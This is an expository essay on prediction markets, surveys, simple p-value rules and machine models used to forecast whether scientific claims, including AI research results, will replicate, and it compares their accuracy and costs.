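Fiona Fidler of the University of Melbourne led repliCATS. Her team used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which members of a small group judge a claim privately, discuss each other's reasoning, and judge it again. A program combines the second set of judgements into a score. The dataset *repliCATS-SCORE* covers 4,000 claims and a pilot study of 25 more, with both rounds of judgements, written reasons, and scores from 38 methods of combining the judgements. When a team tries so many methods on 37 outcomes, some will do well by luck, so the team's best result of 78% is a poor guide to how well a single method chosen in advance would do.

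Mody and colleagues conclude that there are trade-offs between scale and accuracy. Group discussion takes more organising per claim, because several people have to consider it together, whereas a trader can work through 300 claims alone at any hour. Trading isn't cheap either, though, because salaries made up most of the cost of Replication Markets. The main advantage of repliCATS may be its written record, because an editor who reads that a group doubted the way a study measured something can check the measure. Replication Markets collected only optional comments in its surveys, and an editor can't tell from a price of 0.3 why traders doubted a claim.

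Discussion worked less well on newer research. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), participants used a similar protocol to judge 100 claims, and the researchers ran replications of 29. Experienced participants had an average accuracy of 0.57, which was not significantly different from that of beginners. A funder that wants quick judgements in a crisis can't assume that recruiting more experienced people will make the judgements much more accurate.

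### The case for a simple rule

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who writes the blog Replication Index, doubts that crowds are worth using, since betting on success whenever p was below 0.005 had done almost as well as the early markets. A threshold near that value should work, he argues, because journals select significant results, which makes published studies look more powerful than they are. By his calculation, a published p-value of 0.0084 suggests a study with about 50% power, and a repeat of a study with less power would fail more often than not. Where several studies of the same effect exist, he would rather combine them than ask a crowd. He cites an experiment on how the order of survey questions affects answers about life satisfaction. Traders gave it a 72% chance of replicating, but it failed, and a 2005 review had already shown that the original result was unusually large.

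According to his figures, the rule did slightly better than the markets in social psychology and slightly worse in economics and cognitive psychology. It was right on 44 of the 54 social psychology findings, compared with 41 for the markets. On the 49 findings from the other two fields, it was right on 30 and the markets on 34. Most SCORE papers came from outside psychology, so the rule's good record in social psychology is weak evidence of how well it would do on them. The early traders also knew things that p-values don't capture. SCORE's three machine-learning teams, which had more than p-values to work with, did not forecast consistently well.

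Replication Markets built a p-value rule into its opening prices, so the value of its forecasters depends on how much they improved on that rule. The meta score allows a rough comparison because it used the p-value, field and year but no opinions about individual claims. If the published ranges cover all ten scores that the team sent to DARPA, the meta score was right on at least 25 of the 37 claims and had an AUC of at least 0.72. The best score was right on 28, so under that assumption months of surveys and trading added at most three correct claims, although with a sample of only 37 the true benefit could be larger.

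A separate test found only modest evidence that crowds can predict replication outcomes. Chandrashekar and colleagues ran surveys and markets on 28 classic experiments in social psychology and decision-making, which students at the University of Hong Kong then helped to replicate. About 40 to 48 people traded on each study. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for market prices (95% interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 for survey averages (−0.12 to 0.58), compared with 0.58 for markets and 0.56 for surveys in the pooled early studies. Markets and surveys each got 18 of the 28 right, and predicting success every time would have gotten 16. The market correlation was only 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies but 0.56 in the second round of 16, which shows how much results can vary in samples this small.

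Chandrashekar and colleagues accept that p-values are more practical than crowds, since nobody has to collect new data. But they couldn't test the rule properly on their own studies, because some original papers gave no exact p-value and some predictions covered several results. A crowd can still forecast in such cases.

Chandrashekar and colleagues are also unsure whether markets are worth the extra cost over surveys. In their study and the earlier ones, people answered the survey before they traded, and they may have answered more carefully because they knew a market was coming. By the time they traded, they had already thought about each study once, so some of the market's small advantage may come from thinking about it a second time rather than from trading. The researchers recommend an experiment that randomises whether the survey or the market comes first.

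## Proposals and trials for funders, journals and AI, 2017 to 2026

Before the first survey opened, the organisers of Replication Markets looked for journals that would act on replication forecasts. *Replication Markets Team Seeks Journal Partners for Replication Trial* (2018), an open letter from Pfeiffer, Hanson and six colleagues, appeared on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. A participating journal would tell authors that it looked favourably on experimental papers posted in a public archive of submissions. When it received one, it would notify the team, which would quickly send back an estimated chance of replication. The editor would treat the estimate as one factor among several and later report whether the journal had accepted the paper. At that stage the team wanted only an expression of interest to take to DARPA.

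All the journals refused, according to Hanson in *Conquest and Liberation of Academia*. He concluded that journals are happy to publish "sexy papers that don't replicate". An editor of a social science journal who commented on the letter gave the more respectable reason that an ambitious claim with a 75% chance of replicating is better to publish than an obvious one with a 95% chance. That is a good argument against ranking papers by market price, but it doesn't explain why no journal would try using the price as one piece of information among many.

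The closest thing to a journal trial was a later pilot that required less of editors. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* describes how it collected forecasts for three Registered Reports at the *Journal of Development Economics*. In a Registered Report, the journal judges a study's plan before anyone knows the results. The journal had already given the three studies preliminary acceptance, so the forecasts played no part in that decision. They did help readers see which results were surprising.

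Hanson said in Times Higher Education's *Prediction markets offered as boost to science integrity* that forecasting sites without incentives "just typically die", and that funders and major journals could insist on their use. The Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post studies for others to predict, has done better than he expected. By January 2025 it had hosted 100 projects and collected over 53,000 forecasts from more than 4,700 people, or about 11 each. Metaculus' *Transparent Replications* describes another project, which avoids the problem of untested claims by working on a small scale. Since 2022, the organisation Clearer Thinking has picked new psychology papers at random from prestigious journals and tried to replicate them, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict the results.

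DARPA paid for forecasts, but no funder seems to have used them to award grants. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, told The New York Times in 2026 that the agency would identify key ideas in each field and pay to replicate them. The plans also include data-sharing tools and a journal for replications. The newspaper mentions no role for forecasts in choosing the ideas. Jeremy Berg, who once ran one of the agency's institutes, called the plans "painfully naïve" because they would need expensive, long-term commitments.

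### Betting on what historians will think

After these refusals, Hanson stopped counting on journals and funders. By his account, prizes paid for much of science until about 1830, when the leading scientific societies got donors to switch to grants that insiders controlled. He infers that donors care more about association with prestigious scientists than about progress, so his new plan uses that prestige.

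In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, Hanson proposes a market on how historians will rank today's papers. Each paper would have a small chance of being drawn for evaluation in, say, 30 years. Several teams of historians, working separately, would then rank it against other papers of its time by how important and original it was and how much influence it deserved. The median would become the paper's official rank, and its shares would pay more the higher that rank was. Later historians would judge these historians in turn. Traders could sell their shares before the evaluation, as holders of long bonds do before maturity. Meanwhile, a journal could publish the submissions with the highest expected rank.

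In *More Academic Prestige Futures*, Hanson thinks academics would take notice because, if a university hires people whom the market rates poorly, outsiders can ask why its professors don't profit by buying the underpriced shares. In *Reforming Academic Incentives*, he puts the cost at about $5 million for six professors to spend six years ranking past research, and then $100 million to fund ten people chosen by the market. He describes the idea as "more worth trying than known to work".

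He would begin by having historians rank randomly chosen work from 30 to 300 years ago to see whether separate teams agree. That would be a cheap and useful test, but agreement wouldn't prove that the rankings were fair. Historians may all favour people who were famous in their own day, partly because fame made their work influential. Keeping forecasters interested during the long wait would also be difficult. Replication Markets paid monthly survey prizes because its organisers feared that forecasters would lose interest within a year or two.

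### A market that chose the replications

Researchers have also tried using prices for a more modest purpose, to decide which studies to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on 41 experiments. All the experiments were published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018 and used participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers announced in advance that they would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the 17 in between.

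The random picks gave traders a reason to correct the middle prices. Without them, no share in a middle-priced study could have paid anything. A trader who saw a price of 0.55 and believed the right figure was 0.7 would have had no reason to correct it, except perhaps to push the study into the top 12, where it would be tested and its shares could pay. With the random picks, each middle study had a 2-in-17 chance of a test, and the researchers multiplied the payoffs on those studies by 17/2, or 8.5. A share in the example then returned 2/17 × 8.5 × 0.7 = 0.7 on average, the same as if the test were certain. The trader could profit by correcting the price and gained nothing by influencing which studies were tested.

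Liu and colleagues had described the same scheme for SCORE, where giving every claim the same 5% chance of a test would mean multiplying every payoff by 20. The scheme becomes awkward when random tests are rare, because a funder that tested one random claim out of 2,000 would have to multiply its payoffs by 2,000, and a single draw would decide who won most of the money.

Of the top 12 studies, 10 replicated (83%), compared with 4 of the bottom 12 (33%). Both randomly chosen studies failed to replicate. The tests were strong, averaging 1,018 participants against 292 in the originals. Traders were also less optimistic than in the early markets, as the 26 studies tested had an average price of 58.5% and 54% replicated. But the groups were small, so the true replication rate could plausibly be from 52% to 98% for the top group and from 10% to 65% for the bottom one. Holzmeister and colleagues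 call the difference only "suggestive" (p = 0.036). Leaving out the studies in the middle also makes any forecaster look more accurate.

In the Center for Open Science's *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments* (2024), Holzmeister calls the result a "proof of concept" for setting research priorities. Prices alone can't set those priorities, because the funder still has to decide what it wants. A funder that wants to catch false findings should test the lowest-priced claims, while one that wants to learn as much as possible from each test should choose claims priced near 50%, where the outcome is most uncertain. This experiment mostly skipped claims in that range. Either funder would also have to consider how much depends on each claim, which the price doesn't measure.

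### Objections to using the prices

A public price could damage an author's reputation before anyone has tested the work. The letter to journals left open whether the archive would show authors' names. A third of the lowest-priced studies in the decision market replicated, which gives a rough idea of how often a low price would be unfair. Editors could protect authors by keeping prices private, though readers then couldn't use them, or by responding to a low price with a request for more data instead of a rejection.

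Authors might also learn to game the forecasts. A reader of *More Academic Prestige Futures* argued that scientists would find out which features raise a price and manipulate their analyses to produce them. Because so few studies are replicated, false findings could keep high prices for years. The reply was that the problem already exists, so markets would be an improvement as long as they didn't make it worse. They could easily make it worse if the price depends heavily on a single visible number. Under the opening prices in Replication Markets, an author who manipulated a p-value from 0.02 to 0.001 would have raised the starting price from 0.3 to 0.8, and traders would have had to spend points to bring it down. The same reader hoped that markets would reward open data and plans registered in advance, which make manipulation harder.

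Authors could also buy shares in their own papers. Hanson welcomes this because other traders would expect it and profit by pushing the price back down. Like his earlier argument about manipulation, this one holds only if someone informed is trading on that paper.

Another complaint is that a yes-or-no outcome is too crude for messy evidence, and Holzmeister and colleagues largely agree. With a large sample, a replication can count as a success even if the effect is much smaller than the original, and in their study the replicated effects averaged 45% of the original size. Using a yes-or-no measure made little difference to their overall replication rate, which was between 54% and 62% on the alternative measures, but it could mislead about a single paper. Markets can instead pay according to the size of an effect. In the development economics pilot, people's forecasts of effect sizes changed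 little with how the question was asked.

The most basic objection, from Chandrashekar and colleagues, is that a replication is much more informative than a prediction. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, and a false claim has a 2.5% chance of passing. A successful replication then raises the chance that the claim is true to 97%, and a failed one lowers it to 9%. Few market prices deserve that much confidence. But a replication costs about $10,000, so nobody will run one for every paper an editor or official reads. The objection is decisive against using a price to settle an important claim, but has little force against using prices to choose which claims to test.

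### Forecasting whether AI results replicate

In 2020 Liu and colleagues proposed applying the method to research on artificial intelligence. They cited a US National Academies report that, in several systematic efforts to reproduce computational results, more than half of the attempts had failed, mainly because papers gave too little detail about data and code. Earlier work had scored AI papers on signs of good practice, such as how well they documented their methods. Liu and colleagues objected that such scoring doesn't assess a paper's results directly and can't keep up with the number of submissions.

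A market on AI papers would first need a definition of success. Liu and colleagues distinguish three definitions. The weakest requires the authors' own code to give the same result when someone else runs it. A harder test applies the method to different data, and the hardest uses both a new implementation and new data. Forecasts add least to the weakest test, because readers can often run the code themselves once it is public. They lack a reason to report the outcome, but a prize could give them one without any forecasting.

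The largest AI systems have the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues noted that replication of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was largely theoretical because of the computing power it needed. Outsiders most need forecasts for results like this, but the bets can't be settled if nobody can repeat the work. Organisers would have to use surrogate scoring or find a smaller version of the claim that someone has the resources to test.

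Much of the Replication Markets method carries over to AI research. Organisers could take a random sample of claims, survey people before they trade, and run a meta-market on the replication rate of a field such as language processing. They could also use a decision market to pick papers for spot checks. Liu and colleagues also suggested that conferences could use quick forecasts to reject weak papers early. The p-value rule would be harder to apply, since many AI papers report a benchmark score instead of a significance test. That simple rule gave Replication Markets much of its accuracy, so forecasters in an AI market would start with less information.

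The small number of active forecasters is another obstacle. The AAAI 2020 conference received over 8,800 submissions, while Replication Markets at about that time had 1,500 eligible forecasters, of whom only about 150 were active. If each paper needed ten judgements, 150 people would have to make nearly 600 each. Somebody would also have to extract the claims, which most projects did by hand.

The proposal does not seem to have led to a working market on AI papers, and researchers still get little credit for checking them. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told an audience in 2026 that she had tried to replicate an AI paper and failed to match its results. According to The New York Times, a journal rejected her report because it was not novel.

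### Forecasting AI progress

No replication can settle whether AI will reach some level of ability. Forecasters may have to wait many years, and may then disagree about whether it has happened. In *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, Hanson proposes a method for science in general that also applies here. People would bet on what the academic consensus about a broad, plainly worded claim will be in a century or two, and the bets would count only if there is a consensus by then. A sponsor would subsidise the market maker so that traders could earn money by improving the price long before the end.

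Narrow questions are easier to judge, but they may miss what the sponsor cares about. Hanson expects narrow and broad questions to support each other, because some traders would make money by keeping the prices of the two consistent. One commenter objected that bets on a future consensus would encourage researchers to hide data and publish false results. The reply was again that academics already have reasons to do so. On AI questions, some of the best-informed people work for companies with unreleased models, and their trading could make the price more accurate or scare off everyone else.

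Existing markets mostly use narrow questions. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that people on Polymarket and Kalshi bet on scientific topics, including artificial intelligence. One Polymarket contract replaces the vague question of progress in quantum computing with whether a quantum computer will derive the private key of an existing Bitcoin address. The finance researcher Richard Borghesi warns in the article that prices may reflect short-term mood or the wording of a contract.

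Crowds have also badly underestimated AI on at least one clear-cut question. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

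One miss is weak evidence about forecasters in general, and the tournament didn't test the subsidised long-run markets that Hanson wants. More questions about AI would help less than it seems, because people who misjudge the pace of progress will get many of them wrong at once. But the miss is a reason not to pay for AI forecasts by surrogate scoring alone, since the few people who expected faster progress would probably have earned poor scores until the result came in.

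### Machines as forecasters

SCORE hoped to replace the crowd with software that could rate any paper in seconds. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* describes three systems from the programme, all built to predict what human experts would say about a claim. They used very different methods, including simulated markets and analysis of a paper's arguments. The systems matched the general spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Software that imitates a fairly accurate crowd can be less accurate than the crowd, because it may reproduce how often experts are doubtful without identifying which papers deserve doubt.

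Another group let software agents and people trade together. In April 2023 it ran six online markets, each lasting 12 hours, on 30 SCORE claims from six fields, with 97 researchers taking part. It had trained the agents on 402 earlier replications. The group reported in 2026 that mixed markets matched or beat software-only markets, with a few exceptions. A critical review on PREreview, which volunteers wrote with help from AI models, gives reasons to treat this as weak evidence. On their own, the agents priced every claim between about 0.62 and 0.76, predicting that all 30 would replicate, so they were easy to beat. Each field had only five claims. In psychology, the average error was 0.378 when people traded alone and 0.523 in the mixed market. If error means the distance from an outcome of 0 or 1, the mixed market did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have had an error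 of 0.5.

The best evidence on automated forecasting comes from a public competition that the Center for Open Science started in 2025. Teams submitted automated forecasts for claims whose replication results were undisclosed. In the table, a team did better than always forecasting 50% if its best model had a Brier score below 0.25. The last column compares the replication rates of the fifth of claims with the highest forecasts and the fifth with the lowest.

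| Round | Claims scored | Claims that replicated | Teams beating 50% | Gap between top and bottom fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

Before the second round, the organisers released the results of the first for teams to train on. The models then distinguished claims that replicated from those that didn't about as well as the decision market had, though on different studies. Of the claims the models rated in the top fifth, 78% replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth. In the third round, the claims came from research on health behaviour instead of SCORE, and the models were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had got used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds, but cautions that 41 claims are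 too few for firm conclusions. The scores also overstate the teams' performance, because each team's best model was identified only after the results were in.

The organisers want models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone relies on them to evaluate research. The early human markets only just reached that standard, and they were forecasting different claims. Brian Nosek, who directs the center, told The New York Times in April 2026 that the models pick up "some kind of signal" but aren't accurate enough to use alone.

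Cheap machine forecasts therefore don't yet remove the need for people, but they weaken the case for paying a crowd to judge every claim from scratch. An organiser could open each market at the machine's estimate, as Replication Markets did with the p-value rule, and pay traders only for improving on it. If traders rarely improved on it, the organiser could spend the prize money on replications instead. Some replications would still be necessary, because the models are trained on their results, and the third round suggests that the models need new results when applied to a new field.
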